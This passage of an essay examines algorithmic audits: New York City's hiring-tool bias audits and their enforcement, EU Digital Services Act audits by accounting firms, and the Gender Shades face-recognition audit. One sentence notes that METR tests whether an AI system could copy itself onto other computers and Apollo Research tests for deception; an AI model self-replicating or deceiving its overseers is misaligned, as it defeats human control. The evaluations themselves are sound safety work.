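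- **Conducting the audit.** These firms calculate the ratios and write the report that the law requires.
- **Advising on the results.** These firms also suggest ways to reduce bias or, in the case of law firms, to comply with the law.
- **Certifying the audit.** These firms confirm that someone has conducted an audit properly. The two interviewees in this group also conducted audits.

Many firms combined several roles, so a firm could end up auditing a process it had helped to design, and Enron's auditor had a similar problem of independence. Two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed after Enron's collapse, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Others defended closer ties, and one said that working with clients on their data had made a better audit possible. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer,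 which the company regarded as independent. Two interviewees said that preparing companies for audits and giving wider advice on responsible AI paid better than auditing, so the law's main commercial effect may have been to create customers for consultants.

Auditors also struggled to get data. Employers are legally responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the records, and some cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements as reasons not to share them. One auditor had to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get the necessary data. The same auditor said the rules gave so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows with excellent results.

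Some clients had collected no information on race or sex and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. Auditors reported that firms guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, though the rules prohibit this. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the American population is.

The interviews show what could go wrong but not how often it did. Not every known auditor agreed to take part, and the large consulting firms were not doing this work at the time.

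### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues examined the published audits. The team included researchers from several universities and from the ACLU, which had long campaigned for civil rights in hiring. They searched for more than a year and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. The reports came from 31 organisations and 11 known auditors, and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

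The department kept no public collection of audits, and some employers overwrote old results by posting each new audit at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it. They found 2024 follow-up audits for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that an employer uses a tool.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The 2% that Wright and colleagues had found was a share of individual ratios, not of audits. Their reports contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ratios could have been spread over as many as nine of the 13 reports. The later sample was also larger. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the results by sex, by race and by combined categories as separate sets, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of these were sets by sex alone. In 41% of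 the low results, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate, while the rest followed no clear pattern.

Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, since some groups were very small. High ratios were not reassuring either, because some had little to do with the tool. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of reports used it. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Applicants from every group then have the same chance of scoring above the median, so the ratios tend towards 1 however the real tool behaves. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

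In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment submitted during the rule-making, the research institute Data & Society described the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers". An audit of invented applicants does not show how a system treats that population.

Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' data, but readers often could not tell which employers those people had applied to. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that contained identical results for some groups. This may have been lawful, because the rules permit employers to pool their data, but someone applying to JetBlue might be reading mostly about applicants to other companies. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits in which the researchers found duplicate results.

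The reports also contained errors and gaps. An impact ratio cannot, by definition, exceed 1, but 54% of audits included one that did, usually because the auditor had not compared every group with the group with the highest selection rate. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it. In 62%, they could not find the job the tool was used for.

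Companies still made broad claims. One vendor said its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening, but its public report omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. Because the law sets no passing threshold, one auditor used its own. It passed tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

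### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, these applicants outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. Auditors must report the number of applicants with missing data but leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much leaving them out could change the results.

Let *a* be the number of known applicants in a group, *s* the number of them selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The extreme possibilities are that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and the employer rejected every one, or that they all belong to it and the employer selected every one. The group's true selection rate must then lie between

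*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selected half of the men and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be women, and another 40 applicants did not give their sex. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1 for women. If all 40 were women and none were selected, the tool selected 50 of 140 women, or about 36%, and the ratio is 0.71. If all 40 were women and all were selected, it selected 90 of 140, or about 64%, and the ratio is 1.29. Women would then be the most selected group, so under the law's definition the auditor would give them a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.78. A reported ratio of 1 is therefore consistent with an actual ratio below 0.8 for either sex.

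Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. This figure exaggerates the likely problem because the calculation puts all of those applicants into one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. Some groups were also so small that a few unknown applicants could move their ratios to almost any value. If the applicants with missing data have the same mix of groups as the others, the share of lower bounds below 0.8 falls to 28%. That assumption may also be wrong, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

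Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the selection rate for the unknown applicants, which would narrow the range. The employer usually knows which of them it selected. Suppose the tool in the example had selected 20 of the 40. At worst, the 20 it rejected were all women, so the lowest possible selection rate for women becomes 50 of 120, or about 0.42. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.83.

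### The Comptroller re-examines the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

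Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and whose audits contained the duplicates.

No court or agency has confirmed the 17 potential violations. But the sample probably understates the wider problem, because the department took the 32 companies from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers with published audits. These companies had at least tried to comply. The exercise could not detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

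The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published in 2024. The Comptroller's staff found one possible reason when they phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

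Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed and found that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department had also neglected its own enforcement workbook and had not consulted the city's technology office when judging whether companies had complied.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, and it would not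 commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals undermine its claim about non-compliance, because it chose not to look for evidence that could contradict that claim.

### Enforcement under a new mayor

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and chose Samuel Levine to run the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a broad consumer protection push that began with hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers, Delivers Sweeping Protections* announced settlements worth more than $1.8 million for fast food and retail workers, and another $5 million from delivery apps. DLA Piper told employers to expect more investigations and higher penalties under the hiring law too, though law firms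 that advise on compliance have a commercial reason to predict this.

In October 2026 the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for regulating AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. For Local Law 144, this would mean looking for violations without waiting for complaints, which the department had declined to do under its previous leadership.

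### The case for the law

Defenders can value Local Law 144 as a first attempt without claiming that it works well. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) similarly presents the law as the first of its kind in the country and an example of a city acting without comprehensive national legislation.

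The law produced new evidence, including the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed. The Comptroller's review also depended on this evidence, since the department had taken its 32 companies from lists that researchers compiled from employers' websites. Disclosure had some effect through academics, campaigners and a state auditor, but the job seekers who were supposed to use the information mostly could not find it.

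The law also made some companies examine their software. *Null Compliance* argues that this is the most likely way for the law to change the industry, because employers have to measure outcomes and ask whether they need the tools. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audit work had given clients a single document about their AI system and a vocabulary for discussing it. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence is a few interviews and the employer that stopped using its tools in the city. Dropping the software also doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination.

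The strongest defence of the law is that many of its faults come from drafting and the city could correct them. Two proposed changes would not require a better way to measure bias. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. That would remove most of the uncertainty behind null compliance. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers be required to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in one public, machine-readable collection.

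Other fixes involve harder choices. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, so that a bad result would have consequences. But a minimum would give employers another reason to withhold bad results or claim an exemption, so an agency would have to check that they comply. Protecting employers from lawsuits over the ratios they publish would encourage disclosure, but applicants who sue could no longer use a bad audit as evidence, which is one of its few practical uses.

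Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws place duties on vendors, who control the data and can change the tools. One of their interviewees proposed requiring each vendor to publish the audits of all the employers that use its product. New York City has little power over vendors based elsewhere, so this reform would probably have to come from a state or national legislature.

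## Delegated oversight: European platform law and the accounting firms

New York's hiring law puts no duties on the companies that build the software and leaves enforcement to a city department short of resources. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the companies that run the systems, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. But the Act lets each company choose and pay its own auditor, and almost all chose a large accounting firm.

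### The yearly audit

The strictest rules apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Meta, Google, X, TikTok, Temu, Zalando and Pornhub among the companies and sites covered. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. Every year each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights and children (Article 34). It must then take measures to reduce them (Article 35). It also has many narrower obligations, such as handling complaints and labelling advertisements.

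Article 37 requires the company to hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether it complies. A supplementary law, the delegated regulation on audits, gives the details. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) analyses both texts. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not sell the company other services related to the matters under audit, such as consultancy, software or content moderation. The auditor may subcontract part of the work. The company must give the auditor data, testing environments, and access to staff and premises.

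The auditor has to reach its conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing that means less than a guarantee. Auditors work from samples and estimates, so even a properly conducted audit can miss a serious problem.

The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each obligation. Google explains in its published response to its 2025 audit that the last two require recommendations and, where applicable, a timeframe. Under Article 37(5), auditors can leave out anything they could not audit if they explain why.

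The company publishes the audit report and a second report on how it has carried out the recommendations. It can remove confidential information, but the audit report must name the responsible staff and include the contract between the auditor and the company. The audit report that Google (2025) published for its app store also includes documents attesting to the auditor's independence. Readers of New York hiring audits usually get none of these documents or details.

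### Two other ways to look inside a platform

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, call for a "skilled person's report" when it suspects a breach or wants to understand a service's risks, rather than requiring a yearly audit. Ofcom appoints the expert or approves the company's choice, so the decision is largely Ofcom's. It must also obtain such a report before it can order a messaging service to scan for images of child abuse. Ofcom expects to use its powers mainly in serious cases, so most companies may never face a report. Terzis and colleagues add that the Act contains little about the expert's independence and relies on Ofcom's judgement.

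The EU has a separate route for researchers under Article 40. A researcher at a research organisation can apply for data to study a particular systemic risk. If the national regulator approves, it sends the platform a request, and the platform must supply the data or offer an alternative. These "vetted researchers" have no contract with the platform, so they can ask questions the platform would rather avoid. But each project covers only one topic, and no researcher is required to study the others.

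The detailed rules on researcher access took effect only on 29 October 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that platforms had written procedures for access requests but had received none during the period under audit. For roughly half the platforms, auditors marked most of the duties on researcher access "not applicable". The other auditors gave opinions on these duties, judging procedures that nobody had used.

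### How accounting firms could come to define compliance

In a paper published a few months before the first audit reports appeared, Terzis and colleagues warned that the law would let accounting firms and their clients decide what compliance meant.

Terzis and colleagues begin their argument with benchmarks. The Act requires a platform to assess risks "diligently", a word that has to be turned into a test. Under the delegated regulation, the platform proposes the benchmarks first. They expect its compliance department, which also organises and supervises the audit, to do this. An auditor who suggests better benchmarks gives an opinion of "positive with comments", so a platform is unlikely to fail the audit because of a weak benchmark. The platform and the auditor then adjust the benchmarks from year to year, and a platform that dislikes one auditor's tests can look for a more lenient auditor.

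The law also makes it easy for accounting firms to get the work. According to a sentence added to the delegated regulation after the first draft, its conflict-of-interest rules should not exclude a firm that audits the platform's accounts. Terzis and colleagues read this as an invitation to the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They doubt that a firm with both contracts would readily publish a negative report on Google's or Meta's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees.

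A large firm that needs specialists to test such software can hire them as subcontractors. The platform must ensure that they are independent, but it learns about them through the lead firm. Specialists who want more contracts have a reason to soften their criticism, and the lead firm could omit or play down the criticism they do make.

Even an auditor that doesn't want to please its client has to decide what to look for. METR tests whether an AI system could copy itself and survive on other computers, Apollo Research tests for deception, and the Fiddler Auditor tests for qualities such as robustness, fairness and privacy. The Act defines systemic risks so broadly that each of these auditors could run its usual tests and present the results as what the law requires. An auditor that prefers standard, repeatable checks could use Article 37(5) to avoid the hardest social questions.

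Terzis and colleagues sketched three futures for algorithm auditing. In the first, the Big Four accounting firms absorb AI-testing start-ups, negotiate methods with their clients and add algorithm audits to the services they sell. This has a precedent in British railway accounting. William Deloitte and Edwin Waterhouse helped write an 1868 law requiring a form of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised, and the firms became major railway auditors. In the second future, start-ups win the work and offer a range of methods, but investor pressure ties them to the companies they audit. In the third and most hopeful, universities and non-profits develop peer-reviewed methods, remain financially independent of the platforms and pass the audit fees on to other non-profits.

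### Who got the work, and what they reported

The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) counts 17 audits by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. FTI Consulting audited X, and the start-up Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Many of the accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round in late 2025. So far, accounting firms have dominated the audits, much as Terzis and colleagues feared.

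The opinions were harsher than their argument would suggest. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, by KPMG practitioners, reports negative overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services in the first round, although KPMG's later analysis puts the share at 84%, or 16 services. In the second round it was 19 of 23. Most opinions on individual obligations were nevertheless positive:

| Opinions on individual obligations | First round | Second round |
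|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, one of the auditors, calls this steady improvement. But each column adds up to 100%, so the figures evidently leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The second round also included four new platforms.

Auditors gave negative opinions mainly on duties that are easy to check. In the second round, 43% of reports found that the platform had failed to notify people properly of its decisions on content they had flagged, up from 15% a year earlier. Only 5% gave a negative opinion on the duty to identify systemic risks and 9% on the duty to reduce them. No report gave a negative opinion on the rules for recommender systems.

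An auditor can see from the records whether a notice went out on time. Albert found that when first-round auditors examined systemic risks, they mostly checked whether the platform had documented a process and matched each risk to a countermeasure. Platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to make these assessments, but they did not name any feature that the platforms should have assessed.

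As Terzis and colleagues had expected, the audits relied partly on the platforms' own definitions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. EY's report on Facebook uses the text of each article as the criterion and adds the management's definition where there is one. Facebook defines a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It defines posting illegal content "frequently" as breaking the rules seven times in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Auditors also had different interpretations of the duty to let influencers label paid posts, but they found all eight platforms compared in DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compliant.

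Holznagel blames the auditors more than the law. On this reading, a platform may propose how to measure something, but the auditor still has to decide what the Act requires. Publishing the definitions at least lets outsiders dispute them. The Commission can also supply a benchmark, as it did with its July 2025 guidelines on protecting children. When platforms began publishing their third round of reports in late 2026, most compared their child protection measures with these guidelines, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

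### What auditors declined to judge

Auditors left the largest gaps where the Commission was already investigating. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. EY explained that the Commission might hold contrary evidence, though it also said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Auditors gave no opinion on whether Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress had met their main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Terzis and colleagues had expected auditors to avoid questions that were too hard to measure, but the firms' stated reason was that the Commission was already investigating the same questions.

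Holznagel argues that the Act has no exception for matters under investigation, and that these are the matters where an audit is most useful. FTI's audit of X showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion despite an open investigation. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, and FTI still gave X the only negative opinions on systemic risk in the first round. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but never provided it. X also leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. It had treated this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI said it should also have considered whether the policy created risks.

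X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with them. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. According to KPMG, X's second report gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

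This looks like a platform replacing a critical auditor with a more cautious one, but changing auditors is lawful, and some other EU rules require it. Pornhub, by contrast, kept its auditor, FTI, after a negative opinion. In 2026 FTI rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age.

The accounting firms also gave no opinion on how platforms designed, operated or monitored their algorithms. EY wrote in its report on YouTube that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases. Holznagel considers these risks a reason to test the algorithms. The delegated regulation requires such tests only when the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance, but Holznagel thinks that whistleblowers, journalists and researchers had already given auditors enough grounds to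 doubt recommender systems' compliance.

### What the Commission did

Auditors declined to judge so many disputed matters that their conclusions are hard to compare with the Commission's. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the Act up to then, for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026). The company had underestimated how many illegal listings it carried because it relied on a single metric that captured only part of its moderation (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*). KPMG had given no opinion on these duties in 2024, so the decision did not contradict it. But an auditor with access to the company's data could have checked what the metric left out.

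Temu, which the Commission had fined €200 million a few months earlier for similar breaches, had published no audit report by December 2025. Meta avoided a decision by making binding commitments. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA* describes simpler ways to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. EY had declined to judge several of Facebook's duties in both areas. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act.

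In the AliExpress, Temu and Meta cases, the Commission acted where the auditor had given no opinion or where no audit was public, so these cases do not show it overruling a satisfied auditor. The closest known conflict is between an auditor and campaigners, over the Act's requirement that very large platforms offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. EY raised no problem with this option on Facebook and Instagram, while campaign groups had complained that the setting did not persist.

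### The same duties, tested differently

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, an analysis released in January 2026, compared first-round audits of four services on three kinds of obligation. They found that the auditors had tested the same duties in very different ways:

| Obligation | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
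| Show known minors no ads based on profiling | Reported validating how YouTube sorts users by age, with no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors and left age checks unexamined |
| Allow no ad targeting based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Checked that the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

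TikTok received worse audit opinions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube passed on the basis of claims that EY did not support with figures. So an auditor that is open about its limits can make its client look worse than a competitor. Some of the checks also did not test for what the rule was meant to prevent. For example, an advertiser who cannot select people with diabetes may still reach many of them by targeting an interest in sugar-free recipes.

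Solarova and colleagues trace these weaknesses to ISAE 3000, the international standard the auditors used. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some steps themselves. These methods can show that a control exists and works on the day of the check, but a recommender system keeps changing as it learns. The platform's account of its own system may also be wrong. In earlier research on TikTok, 34% of the videos recommended to some accounts came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented on anything.

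The researchers propose adding tests with simulated users, called "sock puppets" in earlier academic audits. To check the ban on profiling minors for advertising, an auditor would create some accounts aged 14 to 17 and others aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of genders, countries and interests. Programs would play videos on each account's topic, such as gaming or fitness, and then use the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors unless their accounts saw significantly fewer ads related to their interests than the adult accounts did.

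The test could catch a platform that ignored age, but it needs a better rule for passing and failing. Suppose 60% of the adults' ads match their interests and 40% of the minors' do. With enough ads, the difference is statistically significant and the platform passes, even though it may still be profiling minors, which the Act prohibits altogether. With too few ads, the test could miss a real difference and fail a platform that obeys the law. Comparing minors with each other would be more informative. If young gaming fans see no more gaming ads than young fitness fans do when both watch the same videos, the platform is probably not using their viewing history to choose ads.

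Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that each platform needs its own programs, that simulated users don't behave much like real people, and that researchers have struggled to replicate such studies. The method cannot assess a company's governance or security, so they present it as an addition to conventional audits. Members of the team do this kind of research themselves. Their sample leaves out the audit of X, which was the most critical of the first round.

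### The accounting firms' case

The accounting firms' strength is their breadth of expertise. An audit covers obligations ranging from complaint forms to the compliance officer's role, and many concern records and procedures. Deloitte stresses that its team combines experts in law, compliance, auditing and regulation, and says the first-round reports came to almost 3,000 pages. Few universities could do this work every year. Accountants are also not always more lenient than specialists. Holistic AI, a specialist firm, issued the only first-round report without a negative opinion, for Wikipedia.

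The firms also have reasons to be cautious. The Commission may hold evidence that an auditor has not seen, and an auditor whose opinion conflicts with a later decision could face legal or professional action. Booking.com told the Commission that other sectors generally reserve reasonable assurance for highly quantitative subjects. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the law's broad and subjective wording and calls for more guidance.

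These reasons do not fully justify the refusals. Reasonable assurance allows for evidence the auditor could not find, so a later finding of breach would not by itself prove negligence. An auditor could also state what evidence it had seen and limit its opinion to that. FTI did give opinions during an investigation, and the only known consequence was losing X as a client. Albert points out that if auditors also stay silent during appeals, the most disputed duties could go without an audit opinion for years. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts the refusals.

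The audit reports are long, but that does not prove the testing was thorough. Solarova and colleagues found the audits of Facebook and Instagram nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the services differ. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content. Holznagel would prefer auditors to send many such reports and record the responses, as investigators had done under an earlier German law. This test is repeatable, as accountants prefer, and would not require them to decide what counts as a risk to democracy.

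Terzis and colleagues suggest changes that regulators could make without rewriting the Act. Regulators could publish a list of the information that auditors should always receive, and require auditors to name any documents a platform refused to hand over. They could also compare reports across firms to see whether some auditors consistently play down certain risks. The Commission could consider such changes in its evaluation of the law, for which *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites evidence.

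## When findings change conduct, and when audits lend false credibility

FTI reached a clear conclusion about X's risk assessments, but it had no power to make X respond. Accountability, as Kun uses the term, needs a forum that can demand answers and impose sanctions.

A court can penalize a company by fining it, and a city council can penalize a police department through its budget. An auditor can only inform such bodies, so an excellent audit may change nothing if no such body exists or if it is unwilling to act. Much weaker evidence can have an effect if it reaches the right people, as the complaints about Apple's credit card did.

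### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues tried to find out which audits lead to change. They sorted their 341 academic papers by what the researchers had examined. Most were audits of a particular product, model or algorithm. Data audits examined the datasets that developers use to train or test models. A few "ecosystem" audits covered the people and institutions around a system, for instance through workshops with families and front-line staff who had dealt with child welfare software. The team then read reports and web pages by auditors outside universities and noted what had happened after the audits.

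| Auditors | Whose work the team read | Effects it found |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 341 papers | Often unclear; press coverage, occasional changes to a system |
| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to systems |
| Civil society groups | Six, including the ACLU | Lawsuits won, moratoriums, systems abolished |
| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | Systems withdrawn and secret contracts disclosed, through Foxglove |
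| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Mostly unclear; some influence on policy through ORCAA |
| Government bodies | The UK's data protection regulator, the US standards institute | Fines, standards |

Journalists had the most effect. Their work contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements. It also helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients.

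The auditor's relationship with the people a system had harmed mattered more to an audit's effect than statistical technique, which varied widely among the effective audits. Foxglove, a non-profit that often works with content moderators and warehouse workers, helped to end the algorithm that graded school-leavers in England in 2020 and another that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. Luminos.Law works for large companies and markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", so outsiders can't tell what it has changed.

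Effective auditors also named a target and asked it for something specific. Critics found ORCAA's audit of HireVue too general to support a specific demand. HireVue did announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Journalists and campaigners put effort into finding harms, publicising results and going to court, while most academics concentrated on measuring bias.

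These choices mattered more than whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company or whether the audit came before or after release. Insiders may see a problem early but fail to persuade their managers, while outsiders can publish freely but may be easy to ignore.

This qualitative comparison cannot show what caused the effects. The team chose ProPublica and The Markup for their prominence, which comes partly from audits that had effects. It also counted press coverage as an effect. Foxglove and the ACLU also sued, so their successes are better evidence of what courts can do with an auditor's findings than of what the findings can do alone.

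### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-documented case of an audit changing products is Gender Shades. In December 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent a version of the paper without company names to the three companies whose programs they had tested (Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++), and gave them time to react before publication. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its program, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months.

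For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They divided the faces into four groups by sex and skin type. The "gap" below is the difference, in percentage points, between a program's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
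|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The programs improved most on darker-skinned women, for whom error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Disparities remained, and the largest was at IBM, whose program still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% on its own version of the test, but it had counted only answers in which the program was at least 99% confident. Amazon had similarly objected to the confidence threshold in the ACLU's test.

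Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit reduced disparities far more in the products it targeted than in others, but their data cannot establish this. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so those two may also have improved. There is better evidence that the audit changed the three products it named. All three companies released new versions within seven months, the improvements came where the audit had found the worst results, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their new versions. The companies also did not have the test photographs, although the published paper explained how to assemble a similar set. Buolamwini led the first audit and co-wrote the follow-up, so she was assessing the effect of her own work, but the error rates are simple counts.

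Publicity worked here partly because the audit compared competitors. A company that did nothing would look worse than a rival that had fixed its program, and the second test let everyone check. The results also reached people with influence. Amazon shareholders cited them in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited them in letters to federal agencies. A report that a company files with a regulator or posts on its own website usually lacks a comparison with rivals, a second test and a supporting campaign. New York's hiring law also relied on publicity, but job seekers could rarely find the audits.

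The gains were narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. To diversify its data, IBM built a collection of photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

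In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. These decisions followed mass protests over the treatment of Black Americans. The audit had given campaigners evidence, but Microsoft's error rates on its test were already very low by then, so the remaining errors are unlikely to explain the company's decision.

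### The audit-washing argument

A company can also use an inadequate audit to give itself or its system false credibility, a practice called *audit-washing*. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term in the title of a 2022 report. In the journal version, *Algorithmic Auditing* (2023), they say that audits have been uniquely helpful in revealing what algorithms do. They also note that an audit can be a condition for immunity from liability, which would give companies a reason to buy even a poor audit.

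The worry about audit-washing is that weak audits replace strong ones and that the appearance of oversight discourages other kinds of scrutiny. It rests on three assumptions: people treat an audit as a sign that a system is safe, they cannot tell a good audit from a bad one, and companies prefer audits that are unlikely to find fault.

HireVue issued a press release about an audit, so it evidently expected the audit to reassure people. Compliance with the DNA software standard has reassured at least one court. But audits do not always reassure, since most of the largest European platforms received negative overall opinions and had to publish them.

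How well readers can judge an audit's quality depends on their expertise and on what the company discloses. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that an auditor had used randomly generated scores because they could compare dozens of public reports. A job applicant would be unlikely to notice this. HireVue's non-disclosure agreement made such checks harder. Weak audits can also keep selling when nobody is deceived, as in Gujarat, where factories went on buying reports that everyone involved knew were unreliable.

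Those factories are also the clearest evidence that companies prefer weak audits, which cost them less. But Pymetrics let academics try to break its safeguards, and Pornhub kept an auditor that had failed it. A company that expects to do well has a reason to pay more for a demanding auditor, provided its customers can recognise one.

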